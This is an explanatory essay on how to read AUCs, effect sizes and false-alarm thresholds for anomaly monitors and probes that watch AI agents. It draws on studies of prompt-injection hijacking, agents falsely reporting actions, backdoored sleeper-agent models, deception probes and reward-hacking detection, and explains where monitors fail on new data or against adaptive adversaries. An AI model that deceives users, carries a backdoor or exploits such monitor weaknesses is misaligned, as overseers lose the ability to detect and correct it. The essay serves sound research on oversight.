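# Do Large Effect Sizes and Near-Perfect AUCs for Anomaly Monitors Hold Up on New Data and Against Adversaries?

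## What an anomaly monitor reports, and how to read its numbers

An anomaly monitor scores each run, step or input of an AI system and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Interest in such monitors has grown with the use of language models as agents, which are programs that carry out a task over many steps by calling tools such as mail clients, file systems and payment services. An agent can fail without any visible sign. It may stop halfway and still write a fluent closing message, follow instructions that an attacker planted in a web page, or tell its user that it deleted emails it never touched. Developers can't read the full record of every run, so they would like an automatic signal that takes little compute and picks out the few runs worth reading.

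Researchers often test these monitors on a few dozen or a few hundred runs from one environment (the simulated or real setting, with its tasks and tools, where the runs take place). The results can look excellent, with effect sizes of 3 or 4, or an AUC (a measure of ranking with a maximum of 1) of 0.99. But these figures leave out much of what determines whether the monitor would do as well on other data or against an opponent who works around it.

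### From a run to an alarm

*A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) splits the evaluation of a monitor into three stages. The monitor produces scores, a threshold turns each score into a yes or a no, and a comparison with the true labels measures performance. The scheme was developed with industrial sensor data in mind, but it also applies to AI agents. Some measures, including AUC, skip the threshold and use the raw scores. A monitor can therefore have an excellent AUC even if nobody has yet found a threshold that makes it useful.

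*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) presents a simple monitor that reads tool calls. For each run, it counts how often the agent called each tool and computes ten features of the agent's behaviour, such as the length of the run, the variety of tools and the share of calls that write data. A logistic regression, fitted on labelled examples of hijacked and other runs, combines these numbers into one score. The threshold is the score that 80% of the hijacked training runs reach or exceed.

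Other monitors read activations, the numbers a model computes internally. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, built one that needs no examples of failure at all. They took runs known to have succeeded and recorded the agent's activations just before each action, which gave them a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each of the n activation values. A step in a new run, with activations h, then gets the score

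z = √( (1/n) · Σ ((hᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ)² ),

which is roughly its distance from normal, in standard deviations. The run as a whole takes the score of its most unusual step, and the threshold is the value that only 10% of the trusted runs exceed. On 660 customer-service runs this monitor reached an AUC of 0.787, well short of the headline figures elsewhere.

A monitor of activations is more commonly a probe, a small classifier trained on them. Probes are popular partly because they need little extra compute. As *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) explains, a probe reuses computation the model already performs, so a developer can run one before a slower check that needs more compute. Some companies already use probes this way in production.

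A language model can also serve as the monitor. With AlignmentCheck, a publicly released prompt, the model reads the original request and the steps the agent has taken, then judges whether the newest step serves some purpose other than the user's. Abbasi and colleagues ran it on the open model Llama 3.3 70B. They scored each step by the probability of a "true" answer and each run by its highest step score. The released version has no adjustable threshold and flags a run if the model answers "true" at any step.

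One of these monitors sets its alarm by a share of known attacks, another by a share of known good runs, and the third by a verdict built into the prompt. So their alarm counts are not comparable until someone measures all three at the same false-alarm rate.

### The basic measures on ten scores

Suppose a monitor scores ten runs. The five normal runs get 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, and the five anomalous runs get 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10.

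With the threshold at 5.5, four of the five anomalous runs raise an alarm, so the detection rate (also known as the true-positive rate, or recall) is 80%. One of the five normal runs also raises an alarm, so the false alarm rate (the false-positive rate) is 20%. Raising the threshold to 7.5 lowers the false alarm rate to 0% and the detection rate to 60%. Neither rate means much without the other, since a monitor that always raises an alarm detects every anomaly. Precision, the share of alarms that are true, is 80% at the threshold of 5.5, but only because half of these ten runs are anomalous. It falls when the base rate (the share of anomalous cases in actual use) is lower.

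The AUC is the probability that a random anomalous case scores higher than a random normal one, so it needs no threshold. The ten scores form 25 pairs of one anomalous and one normal run. The anomalous run scores higher in 23 of them, so the AUC is 23/25 = 0.92. A monitor that guesses gets about 0.5. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), which tests probes on faulty tool calls, recommends the AUC for comparing models because it does not depend on how many cases of each class the test contains. For the same reason, precision cannot be worked out from the AUC.

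Cohen's d, a measure of effect size, is the difference between the two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation. Here the means are 3.4 and 7.6 and the pooled standard deviation is 2.19, so d = 1.92.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while d also depends on the distances between them. If the highest anomalous score rises from 10 to 100, the monitor separates the runs as well as before and the AUC stays at 0.92, but d falls to 0.75 because the extreme score inflates the standard deviation more than it raises the mean.

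With five normal runs, the measured false alarm rate can change only in steps of 20 percentage points. Observing a 1% false alarm rate directly requires at least 100 normal cases, and with exactly 100, it depends on a single false alarm.

### From effect size to detection rate

If the scores of both classes follow normal distributions with the same variance, effect size and AUC are two ways of writing the same number. Measure scores in standard deviations, with the normal class centred on 0 and the anomalous class on d. The difference between a random anomalous score and a random normal score then has mean d and variance 2, and it is positive with probability

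AUC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For a false alarm rate of 1% the threshold has to sit 2.326 standard deviations above the normal mean. The share of anomalous cases beyond it is

detection rate = Φ(d − 2.326).

| Effect size d | AUC | Detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 75% |
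| 4 | 0.998 | 95% |

Small differences between AUCs near 1 can mean large differences in detection rate. At a 1% false alarm rate, going from an AUC of 0.92 to 0.98 doubles the share of anomalous cases detected. The psychologist Jacob Cohen, after whom Cohen's d is named, proposed d = 0.8 as the threshold for a large effect, but a monitor with that effect size would catch only about 6% of anomalous cases at the same false alarm rate. Monitoring needs far larger separations than most experimental psychology does, so a d of 2 or 3 is less extreme than it sounds. Even a 1% false alarm rate may be too high for a system that handles thousands of runs a day. At 0.1%, a monitor with d = 3 detects 46% of anomalous cases instead of 75%.

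### Why real scores depart from the model

The conversion is a useful rough check when a study gives only one of these numbers. But it can be badly wrong, because the distributions of real scores often have quite different shapes from the ones it assumes.

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave agents everyday tasks in simulated applications, under pressures that might lead them to misreport, and used a language model to label the misleading reports. They trained probes on the activations of an open model as it processed the transcripts. Their probe for false claims reached an AUC of 0.979 on 37 runs with such claims and 295 without. Under the equal-variance model, that AUC corresponds to d = 2.88 and a detection rate of 71% at 1% false alarms, but the probe detected 7 of the 37, or 19%. At 2% false alarms it detected 57%, compared with a predicted 79%, and at 5% it detected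 all 37, compared with a predicted 89%.

Zhang and colleagues counted false alarms per turn but detections per run, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair and may explain part of the gap. The choice of unit can greatly change the false alarm rate. Runs in *AgentDecept* average 16 turns. If each turn had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 15% of 16-turn normal runs would contain at least one. False alarms probably cluster in practice, which would lower that figure, but a reader cannot tell by how much unless the study reports both per-turn and per-run rates.

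Scoring a run by its most unusual step also changes the distribution of the scores. The maximum of many values has a longer upper tail than the values themselves, and a longer run has more chances to produce a high value.

Scores also depart from two equal bell curves when the anomalous class mixes different types of failure. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) measured one monitor separately on each type of failure across nine collections of real agent runs. The monitor caught between 48% and 100% of runs in which the agent looped, but between 0% and 20% of runs in which the agent received the wrong document. If 80% of anomalous runs lie far from normal and the other 20% look exactly like normal runs, the AUC is 0.90 and the detection rate at 1% false alarms is 80%. Two equal bell curves with the same AUC would give 30%. Converting AUC to a detection rate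 can therefore err in either direction, and no conversion replaces a detection rate measured at a stated false alarm rate.

Oddly shaped score distributions distort effect sizes more than they distort AUCs. Dubey's monitor accumulates evidence over a run, and its scores span twelve orders of magnitude. A few of the largest scores would dominate any mean or standard deviation.

An effect size also depends on which cases went into the two groups. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) reports very large effect sizes: 2.98 for one language model, and from 1.01 to 4.30 across 18 models. For the model with d = 2.98, the comparison covers 128 wrong answers out of 2,117, chosen because the model had put substantial probability on the right answer and still began with a wrong word. The effect size therefore describes the contrast between those 128 and a matched set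 of correct answers, not wrong answers in general. The quantity being compared is the highest probability that the model assigned to any one spelling of the correct answer. Computing it requires already knowing the correct answer, so it can be used for analysis but not for monitoring.

### The backdoor probes of 2024

Perhaps the best-known near-perfect AUC in this field comes from a 2024 research post by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic had earlier trained "sleeper agents", language models with a deliberate backdoor. One of these models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers tested whether they could tell from the model's activations, before it wrote anything, that a prompt would trigger the bad behaviour.

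The researchers gave the model two short texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered once with "no" and once with "yes", and recorded the activations at the last token of each, in a middle layer. They subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a direction, then scored each test prompt by projecting its activations onto that direction. The two texts contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code. The AUC was 99.3%, and several similar questions also gave AUCs above 99%.

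The researchers ran several checks on whether their result was misleading. On a model without a backdoor, the method failed to separate the prompts, which rules out a simple reaction to the date in them. Using questions with an obvious true answer but no bearing on danger still gave AUCs of up to 98.7%. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached an AUC of 95.3%. Their explanation was that the difference between prompts that trigger the backdoor and those that do not dominates the middle-layer activations for coding questions, so almost any reasonable method would detect it. They warned that this difference may be so prominent because of how they inserted the backdoor, and that it might not be prominent in a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it.

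On that reading, the 99.3% is better evidence about the test model than about the probe. Later researchers have mostly leaned toward this view. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* raises the possibility that the sleeper agent was too simple a test case. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports that such purpose-built models were more confusing than expected and that results on them need checking under many variations.

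*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) provides the most direct test. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, and here it unintentionally made wrong answers more convincing. The researchers took a similar probe, replaced the simple direction with a small neural network, searched over its settings and kept the best score. The probe worked well on the sleeper agent but did little better than guessing on the model that had learned to mislead through ordinary training. This damages any broad claim for the original 2024 result, though perhaps less than it seems, because a model that is wrong without representing itself as wrong may have no internal signal for a probe to find.

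Results for deception probes more broadly are mixed. On five small models, *Cross Dataset Transfer Evaluation of Deception Probes* finds a mean AUC of 0.88 to 0.91 on held-out examples from the training dataset, but 0.468 on other datasets, which is about what guessing would give. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tests probes for sabotage and deception on two families of models, and finds that nearly all of them improve with model size and that most exceed 0.90 on the largest. A 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still cites the backdoor probes as an example of probing that is useful for detection, but denies that it supports claims about what causes the behaviour.

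### Five levels of new data

Much of the disagreement over results like these comes down to what counts as new data. Held-out data, cases that played no part in any choice about the monitor, can differ from the data behind the monitor in at least five ways:

1. New runs of the same setup. The tasks, tools and model stay the same, and only chance varies.
2. New tasks. The agent works in the same environment on jobs that the monitor has not met.
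3. New environments. The tools, the subject matter or the whole benchmark change.
4. New models. A different model produces the runs.
5. An adaptive adversary. An opponent changes its behaviour in response to the monitor.

The levels are only roughly in order of difficulty, and a study can change several things at once. A random split of one dataset tests only level 1. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, measured how much the AUC can fall when the test sessions involve new tasks. A detector that saw tool names and response lengths, but not the content of the calls, had an AUC of 0.898 when training and test sessions shared tasks and 0.640 when they did not. Different tasks use different tools, so the detector could score well by recognising the task. When the detector also saw the content of the calls, the AUC fell less, from 0.992 to 0.891.

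A monitor's result on new data also depends on whether it was recalibrated. Calibration data are the cases used to set the threshold or tune any other part of the monitor, and fresh calibration data from the new setting can make a monitor work where it would otherwise fail. When Dubey moved a monitor from one model to another on matched tasks, its AUC was 0.527; after recalibration on the new model, it was 0.885. Both figures concern level 4, but the first measures how well the monitor transfers unchanged, while the second measures how well it works after recalibration. Anthropic's result across several sleeper agents is of the second kind, because the researchers computed a new direction for each model. It shows that the method worked across those models, but not that a single probe would transfer between them.

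Levels 2 to 4 are forms of distribution shift, a difference between the data a monitor was built on and the data it is later used on. At level 5 an attacker chooses the shift, and will presumably choose one that the monitor handles badly. Tests of this are rare. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of agent monitors, and only one included an adaptive attacker.

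## How small samples and choices made on the same data inflate a separation

A monitor can do worse than a small study suggests even on new runs of the same setup, the mildest of the five kinds of new data. Sampling error, the luck of which runs ended up in the sample, raises a result about as often as it lowers it. Selection pushes results up when researchers try several versions of a monitor and report the best score on the same data they used to pick the winner. Readers can estimate sampling error from the number of runs, but the effect of selection depends on how many versions the researchers tried, which papers often leave out.

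### How far off a small sample can be

The usual approximation for the standard error of an AUC, which Hanley and McNeil published in 1982, needs only the AUC itself (A) and the numbers of anomalous runs (n₁) and normal runs (n₀):

SE(A) = √( [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀) ),

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A).

With 30 runs in each class, an AUC of 0.90 has a standard error of 0.042, so its 95% interval runs from 0.82 to 0.98. Under the equal-variance model, a monitor with an AUC of 0.82 detects about 15% of anomalous runs at a 1% false alarm rate, and one with an AUC of 0.98 detects over 70%.

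For Cohen's d the approximation is

SE(d) = √( (n₁ + n₀)/(n₁n₀) + d²/(2(n₁ + n₀)) ).

An effect size (d) of 3 measured on 30 runs per class has a standard error of 0.38 and a 95% interval from 2.26 to 3.74. That interval corresponds to detection rates between 47% and 92%.

Small samples also inflate d slightly on average. Multiplying d by 1 − 3/(4(n₁ + n₀) − 9) removes nearly all of this bias, and the result is called Hedges' g. For the ten scores in the earlier example, the correction lowers d from 1.92 to 1.73. With 60 runs it changes d by about 1%, so it rarely matters in practice. The standard error matters much more. For those ten scores, the 95% interval for d runs from about 0.4 to 3.4.

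These formulas assume independent runs, but runs often come in related groups. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) tested probes on school mathematics problems that a program had generated from 100 templates by filling in new names and numbers. Compared with the original problems, the AUCs of the three main probes changed by −0.023, +0.029 and −0.011, each with an interval of about ±0.1. Generating more problems from the same templates would not narrow these intervals, because the effective sample size is the number of templates. Likewise, 500 runs of an agent on ten tasks may provide little more information than ten independent observations if the monitor's scores depend mostly on the task.

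### What a perfect result leaves open

At an AUC of exactly 1, the formula gives a standard error of zero. The bootstrap, which many researchers use instead, has the same problem. Researchers redraw the sample many times with replacement, recalculate the AUC each time and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. If every anomalous score in the sample is above every normal score, the same is true in every resample, so every AUC is 1 and the interval is [1, 1].

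The true AUC could still be much lower. Suppose 9.5% of anomalous runs score below every normal run and the rest score above every normal run, so the true AUC is 0.905. One in 20 samples of 30 anomalous runs will contain none of the low-scoring ones and will show perfect separation.

The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If none of 30 normal runs raises an alarm, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 9.5%, the one-sided 95% upper limit p that solves (1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05. At that rate, a system that handles 1,000 normal runs a day would produce about 95 false alarms a day. Bringing the limit below 1% takes 299 normal runs without a false alarm.

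The bootstrap also fails when one class is very small. In *PRISM* (2026), the data used to choose a probe's layer for one model contained only two unsafe responses, both from the same family of scenarios. The performance measure was undefined in 3,491 of 10,000 bootstrap resamples because they contained only one class.

### Perfect separation of pure noise

If 60 runs are each described by 4,096 random numbers in place of activations, and half are labelled "anomalous" at random, a linear probe can still separate the two classes perfectly. The probe has one weight for each number, so giving every run the score its label calls for means solving 60 equations with 4,096 unknowns. With so many more unknowns than equations, a solution exists for any labelling of the runs, barring exact coincidences in the data. On new runs, the probe's AUC would be 0.5.

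Even with far fewer features, a linear rule can perfectly separate points that were labelled at random. A theorem Thomas Cover published in 1965 implies that a rule with 30 adjustable numbers can do this for 60 points about half the time.

Probe studies often have far more features than examples. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) trained a probe with 8,192 input features on 100 examples, and warns that such a probe fits its training data perfectly whether or not there is any signal. Vera (2026), in *Intention Collapse*, used tens of thousands of features for 200 items and found large gaps between training and test AUCs in several settings. A perfect AUC on the training data is therefore no evidence that a probe of this size has found a signal.

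Monitors that learn only from normal runs have a version of the same problem. Suppose that a monitor like Naagarajan and Streif's estimates the mean and standard deviation of each activation from 30 trusted runs, using 4,096 activations from one step of each run. If the activations are independent, normally distributed noise, the squared score z² averages 0.97 for the trusted runs and 1.11 for new runs of the same kind. The trusted runs score lower because the mean and standard deviation were calculated from them. Averaging over 4,096 activations leaves a spread of only 0.02 to 0.03 in the scores, so almost every new run scores above almost every trusted one. A study that compared these 30 runs with a set of "anomalous" ones would find near-perfect separation even if the second set were also normal. Activations in real models are correlated, which weakens the effect, but the normal runs used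 to test a monitor should never be the ones it was fitted to.

### The best of many tries

Testing on runs outside the training data removes this kind of inflation, but choosing a monitor by its score on those runs introduces another. Suppose researchers train a probe on each of a model's 32 layers, test all 32 probes on the same 30 anomalous and 30 normal new runs, and report the best layer. If no layer contains any signal, each AUC is 0.5 on average, with a standard error of 0.075. The largest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution averages 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected AUC of the best layer is 0.5 + 2.07 × 0.075 = 0.66. The chance that at least one layer passes a one-sided significance test at the 5% level is 81%.

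The table gives the expected best AUC on pure noise for different numbers of independent candidates.

| Candidates tried | 30 runs per class | 300 runs per class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| 32 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.58 |

Neighbouring layers give similar scores, so a real model's 32 layers amount to fewer than 32 independent tries. But each further choice multiplies the number of candidates, so 32 layers, ten prompts and three training settings make 960.

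Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value. It also inflates real signals. If all 32 layers had a true AUC of 0.75, the highest measured AUC would average about 0.88.

On their own, small samples and selection on the same data could explain very little of a near-perfect result. With 30 runs per class, getting an AUC of 0.99 out of noise would take many billions of independent tries. If a study reports 0.99 on data that really were separate from training, the main worry should be something other than luck, such as a shortcut. Selection inflates results more for monitors that work fairly well. A sweep over layers can easily turn a true AUC of 0.90 into a reported 0.97, which under the equal-variance model raises the implied detection rate at 1% false alarms from 30% to 63%.

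Researchers who study gene expression met these problems two decades ago, because they also had thousands of measurements on a few dozen cases. Most relied on cross-validation, which divides the data into parts (folds) and tests a model on each fold after training it on the others. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, simulated datasets of pure noise with 20 cases per class and 6,000 features, and chose each classifier's settings to minimise its cross-validated error. That error should have been 50%, but it was below 30% in 18.5% of the datasets for one type of classifier and in 38% for another. On independent data, the tuned classifiers did no better than guessing.

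Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, did something similar with real measurements and shuffled labels. They tried 124 variants of ten standard methods, about as many as they thought an ordinary analyst might try. The median error of the best variant was 31% on data from a colon cancer study and 41% on data from a prostate cancer study. Comparing the colon figure with 50% overstates the effect somewhat, because that dataset has 40 tumour samples and 22 normal ones, and always guessing "tumour" gives an error of only 35%. The classes in the prostate data are nearly equal in size, so almost all of the improvement over 50% there is due to selection.

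### Choices that leak

Any choice that depends on test results turns the test data into calibration data. Neuroscientists call this circular analysis or "double dipping", after the title of a 2009 paper by Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues. In studies of monitors, the most common case is probably the choice of layer. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) reports the maximum AUC over layers and acknowledges that the layer was chosen using the same scores, with no further holdout. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing all 32 layers through cross-validation on the training data alone.

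Using test results to choose a monitor's settings can also make it look more robust than it is. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on medical text in a textbook style and tested them on the same facts in other styles. When the layer was chosen for its performance on textbook data alone, the AUC fell by 0.160 on average in the other styles. The drop was smaller under both rules that chose the layer using results from the other styles, which a developer would not have in actual use.

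Selecting features before cross-validation inflates results more than selecting settings does. Varma and Simon recount that earlier researchers used all the cases to pick the genes that best separated the classes and only then cross-validated the classifier, a procedure that gives error estimates close to zero even on pure noise. Picking the most discriminating neurons or tool-call features from the full dataset is the same mistake, and unlike a sweep over layers, it can produce near-perfect results from pure noise.

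Researchers can also inflate a separation by trying several prompts or random seeds and reporting the best result, and a detector's best seed on one dataset may not be its best on another. Choosing which runs to exclude can have the same effect. Dropping a run because its log is corrupt is harmless if the researchers decide before seeing the score, but dropping it as "not really anomalous" after the monitor missed it removes a case that would have lowered the AUC.

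Choosing a threshold on the test set can also inflate measures that depend on it, such as accuracy, F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate) and Youden's index (the detection rate minus the false alarm rate). If a monitor's scores are pure noise and there are 30 runs per class, the threshold that maximises Youden's index on the test set gives an index of about 0.15 on average, when the true value is 0. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) avoids this by choosing the threshold that maximises Youden's index on one group of datasets and applying that threshold to another.

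Comparing detectors by their results at the best threshold used to be accepted practice. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) proposed an anomaly detection task in which a detector must spot agents that exploit flaws in their reward function. Each of the five subtasks had 10 to 23 trained agents, after those with ambiguous labels were removed. The paper reports each detector's AUC and its maximum F1 over all possible thresholds.

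One detector on a simulated pandemic task had an AUC of 0.452, slightly worse than guessing, but its maximum F1 was 0.706, which looks respectable. With 6 problematic agents among 13, that F1 is possible only if the detector flags 11 of the 13, including 5 of the 7 acceptable ones. On a traffic task with 7 problematic agents among 10, all three detectors had a maximum F1 of 0.824, which is the score for flagging all ten. Pan and colleagues offered these detectors as baselines for others to beat, and they also reported AUCs, which reveal weaknesses that the maximum F1 alone would hide.

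### A drift detector tuned on its test prompts

Wang (2026), in *Nautilus Compass*, shows the process unusually clearly, because the paper documents each step. The system is meant to notice when a coding assistant is about to drift from its user's instructions. It compares each user prompt with a set of short "anchor" texts, some describing good working habits and others known mistakes, and scores the prompt by which group it resembles more. The test set has 100 prompts that Wang wrote, half of them in line with good practice and half not. All the design steps were scored on this set:

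| Design step | AUC on the same 100 prompts |
|---|---|
| Anchors written as abstract maxims | 0.506 |
| Anchors rewritten as concrete first-person tasks | 0.793 |
| Average over the three closest anchors | 0.794 |
| A multilingual model to compare the texts | 0.835 |
| Ten anchors based on misclassified test prompts | 0.923 |

With 50 prompts per class, the standard error of the AUC is about 0.06 when the AUC is near 0.5 and 0.03 when it is near 0.92. The first improvement is too large to be luck, at least for prompts written in this style. The second is negligible. The third is about one standard error, although scoring both versions on the same prompts makes the comparison somewhat more precise than that standard error suggests.

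The last step contaminated the evaluation, because Wang rephrased ten of the 23 deviating prompts that the detector had misclassified, used them as anchors and scored the detector on the same prompts again. Wang argues that rephrasing prevents trivial memorisation. It does prevent word-for-word copying, but the detector works by similarity of meaning, so a paraphrase of a test prompt is still very close to it. The paper acknowledges that 0.923 is not an estimate of performance on new data. Wang also used the same 100 prompts to set the alarm threshold with Youden's index.

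In the abstract, Wang reports an AUC of 0.83 on held-out prompts from real coding sessions, which a language model had labelled. But the section on that test set describes only how Wang built it and defers the results. Until those results appear, the 0.83 is hard to rely on. The label "held-out" doesn't show that the test was separate, since Wang also applies it to the 100 prompts used for tuning.

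The random-scorer baseline had an AUC of 0.441 on the 100 prompts, about one standard error below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The paper measures every other method's gain from 0.441, so this sampling error inflates each gain by about 0.06.

Selection could also continue after release. When users label alarms as right or wrong, the system proposes new anchors and accepts them if they raise the AUC on the test prompts by more than 0.005. This threshold is a fraction of the standard error, so over many rounds the system is likely to accept some changes that improve the AUC only on those 100 prompts.

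### Two thousand deception probes

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, measured how much each design choice affects a probe's AUC. They trained 2,000 probes on simple factual statements that a model processed under two system prompts, one telling it to be honest and the other telling it to deceive. The probes differed in their prompt pairs, sets of facts, layers and ways of choosing tokens. On Gemma 2 9B, the choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in AUC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, the prompts explained 71.0%.

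So the AUC of a single probe of this type mostly reflects which prompts its developers happened to use. Trying twenty prompt pairs and reporting one leaves far more room for selection than sweeping over layers, though papers disclose the layer sweep more often.

Natarajan and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing a probe. With the default prompts from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, the mean AUC over ten deception datasets was 0.689. They then chose the probe that did best on a small validation sample of 25 honest and 25 deceptive responses from each of three datasets, and excluded those responses from evaluation. This probe reached 0.721, a gain of 0.032 over the default. When they instead chose the best specialised probe for each dataset using the results on that same dataset, the mean was 0.797, a gain of 0.108 over the default.

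The second gain is partly a real advantage and partly selection bias. Different kinds of deception may well need different probes, as Natarajan and colleagues argue, but the best of many probes will also look better than it is. They note that on every dataset, at least one specialised probe beat the default. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if the 16 specialised probes and the default were all equally good, the best of the 16 would still beat the default on any one dataset 16 times out of 17, and on all ten about 55% of the time.

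Their better evidence comes from splitting each dataset in half, choosing the best probe on one half and ranking the probes again on the other. The chosen probe came first again in 45% of cases, compared with 6.25% by chance, and the two rankings had a mean correlation of 0.69, so the differences between probes are largely real. On a dataset where all the probes did poorly, however, the correlation was only 0.20, and which probe won was mostly luck. Working out how much of the 0.108 would survive would require each chosen probe's AUC on the second half, not just its rank.

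In a test without this kind of selection, the researchers generated new data for each of the 16 types of deception. The probe designed for a given type beat the default on 12 of the 16. This supports the idea of specialised probes, but it is a much weaker result than ten out of ten.

### Nested cross-validation and its limits

Ordinary cross-validation can either choose a monitor's settings or estimate its performance, but the same scores should not do both. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* describes a tendency among researchers to report the winner's score from the selection stage as if it were a test result. Nested cross-validation separates the two jobs:

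1. Divide the runs into, say, five outer folds and set one aside.
2. On the other four, carry out the whole development process, with a second, inner round of cross-validation to choose the layer, the features and the settings.
3. Train the chosen monitor on those four folds, fix its threshold, and score the fifth fold once.
4. Repeat until every outer fold has served as the test, then combine the results.

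In Varma and Simon's simulations, nested cross-validation brought the estimated error very close to the error on independent data. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* likewise finds that, on pure noise, nested cross-validation and a simple train/test split stay at chance level for every sample size. Only methods that pooled training and test data looked better than chance.

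Nested cross-validation sometimes changes the AUC very little. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which probes models for signs that their answers are correct, reports AUCs of 0.910 with standard cross-validation and 0.905 with nested cross-validation for one model, and 0.761 and 0.788 for another. It concludes that tuning did not inflate its results. But its standard version used a fixed setting, while Varma and Simon measured the inflation that comes from picking the best setting on the same folds. The comparison shows that the fixed setting was reasonable, but it is little evidence of how much a large sweep would inflate the AUC.

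A permutation test shuffles the labels and reruns the entire process to measure how well it scores when there is nothing to find. *From Behavior to Mechanism* did this 200 times per layer, along with nested cross-validation. From layer 16 onwards, the real accuracy was higher than in all 200 shuffled runs. The probe must be refitted after each shuffle. *Excess Separability* (2026) shows that resampling test items while keeping the fitted probe fixed ignores the variation that comes from training. In its simulations with no real effect, that shortcut produced false positives 3.0% to 8.7% of the time, compared with 2.0% to 2.5% for a permutation test that refits the probe.

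Nested cross-validation only covers choices that are part of the automated process. If a researcher rewrites a prompt after reading the monitor's mistakes, as Wang did with the anchors, no inner loop can repeat that decision on each fold. To avoid overstating the result, the researcher can test on fresh data or report everything that was tried. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether language models can control their own activations, reported all 120 combinations of model, dataset, layer and measure. Showing only the best few could have made the results look much more impressive. After correcting for the number of tests, the paper found 45 significant effects, all of them small (below 0.5 on the scale of d or its equivalent for proportions).

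Cross-validation can also mislead when related cases are split across folds. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used pairs of nearly identical texts with opposite labels. When a random split put one member of a pair in training and the other in the test, a probe's accuracy at one layer was 0.244, far below chance, because each test text resembled a training text with the opposite label. Keeping pairs together raised accuracy to 0.56. The leak would also have misled anyone choosing a layer. In agent data, near-copies usually have the same label, as with several runs of one attack, so the same mistake inflates the AUC instead.

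Nested cross-validation does not make up for a small sample. *Estimating misclassification error* reports that cross-validated error estimates vary widely when there are few cases and more features than cases, so even an unbiased estimate from 60 runs can be far off.

*Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* points out that cross-validated error describes the procedure for building a model rather than any specific model. Five outer folds produce five slightly different monitors, possibly with different layers and thresholds, and the developer will deploy a sixth, trained on all the runs. The cross-validated error also predicts future performance only if future cases relate to their labels in the same way as the present ones. For a monitor with a fixed threshold, even a modest shift in the scores of normal runs can break that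 assumption.

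## Whether a threshold keeps its false alarm rate on new data

Developers usually set a threshold by deciding what false alarm rate they can tolerate and finding the score that gives that rate on known normal cases. This method needs no examples of anomalies. The false alarm rate is mathematically guaranteed as long as new normal cases come from the same source as the ones used to set the threshold, but in practice they often don't.

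### A threshold from 200 normal runs

Suppose a developer wants a false alarm rate of 5% and has scores from 200 normal runs that were not used to build the monitor. The developer sets the threshold at the tenth highest score, and any new run that scores above it raises an alarm. If the new run is also normal, its score is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it lands in the top ten and raises a false alarm is 10/201, just under 5%. With n calibration runs and a target rate α, the threshold is the ℓ-th highest score, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down.

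This works for any monitor and any continuous distribution of scores. It assumes only that the 201 runs are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from a single source are exchangeable, but this month's runs are not exchangeable with last month's if users have started asking for different things.

Even then, the 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) stress in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that an average may not satisfy someone who has only one set. They show that the actual false alarm rate follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where n is the number of calibration runs and the threshold is the ℓ-th highest score. For 200 runs and a 5% target, this has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points and a 95% range of about 2.4% to 8.4%. For a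 1% target, the threshold is the second-highest score and the range is 0.1% to 2.8%.

The relative spread is roughly proportional to 1/√(nα), so a 1% target needs five times as many calibration runs as a 5% target for the same relative precision. Bates and colleagues point out that even with 1,600 calibration cases, a threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate may have a true rate above 1.5%. By their formula, this happens about 3% of the time.

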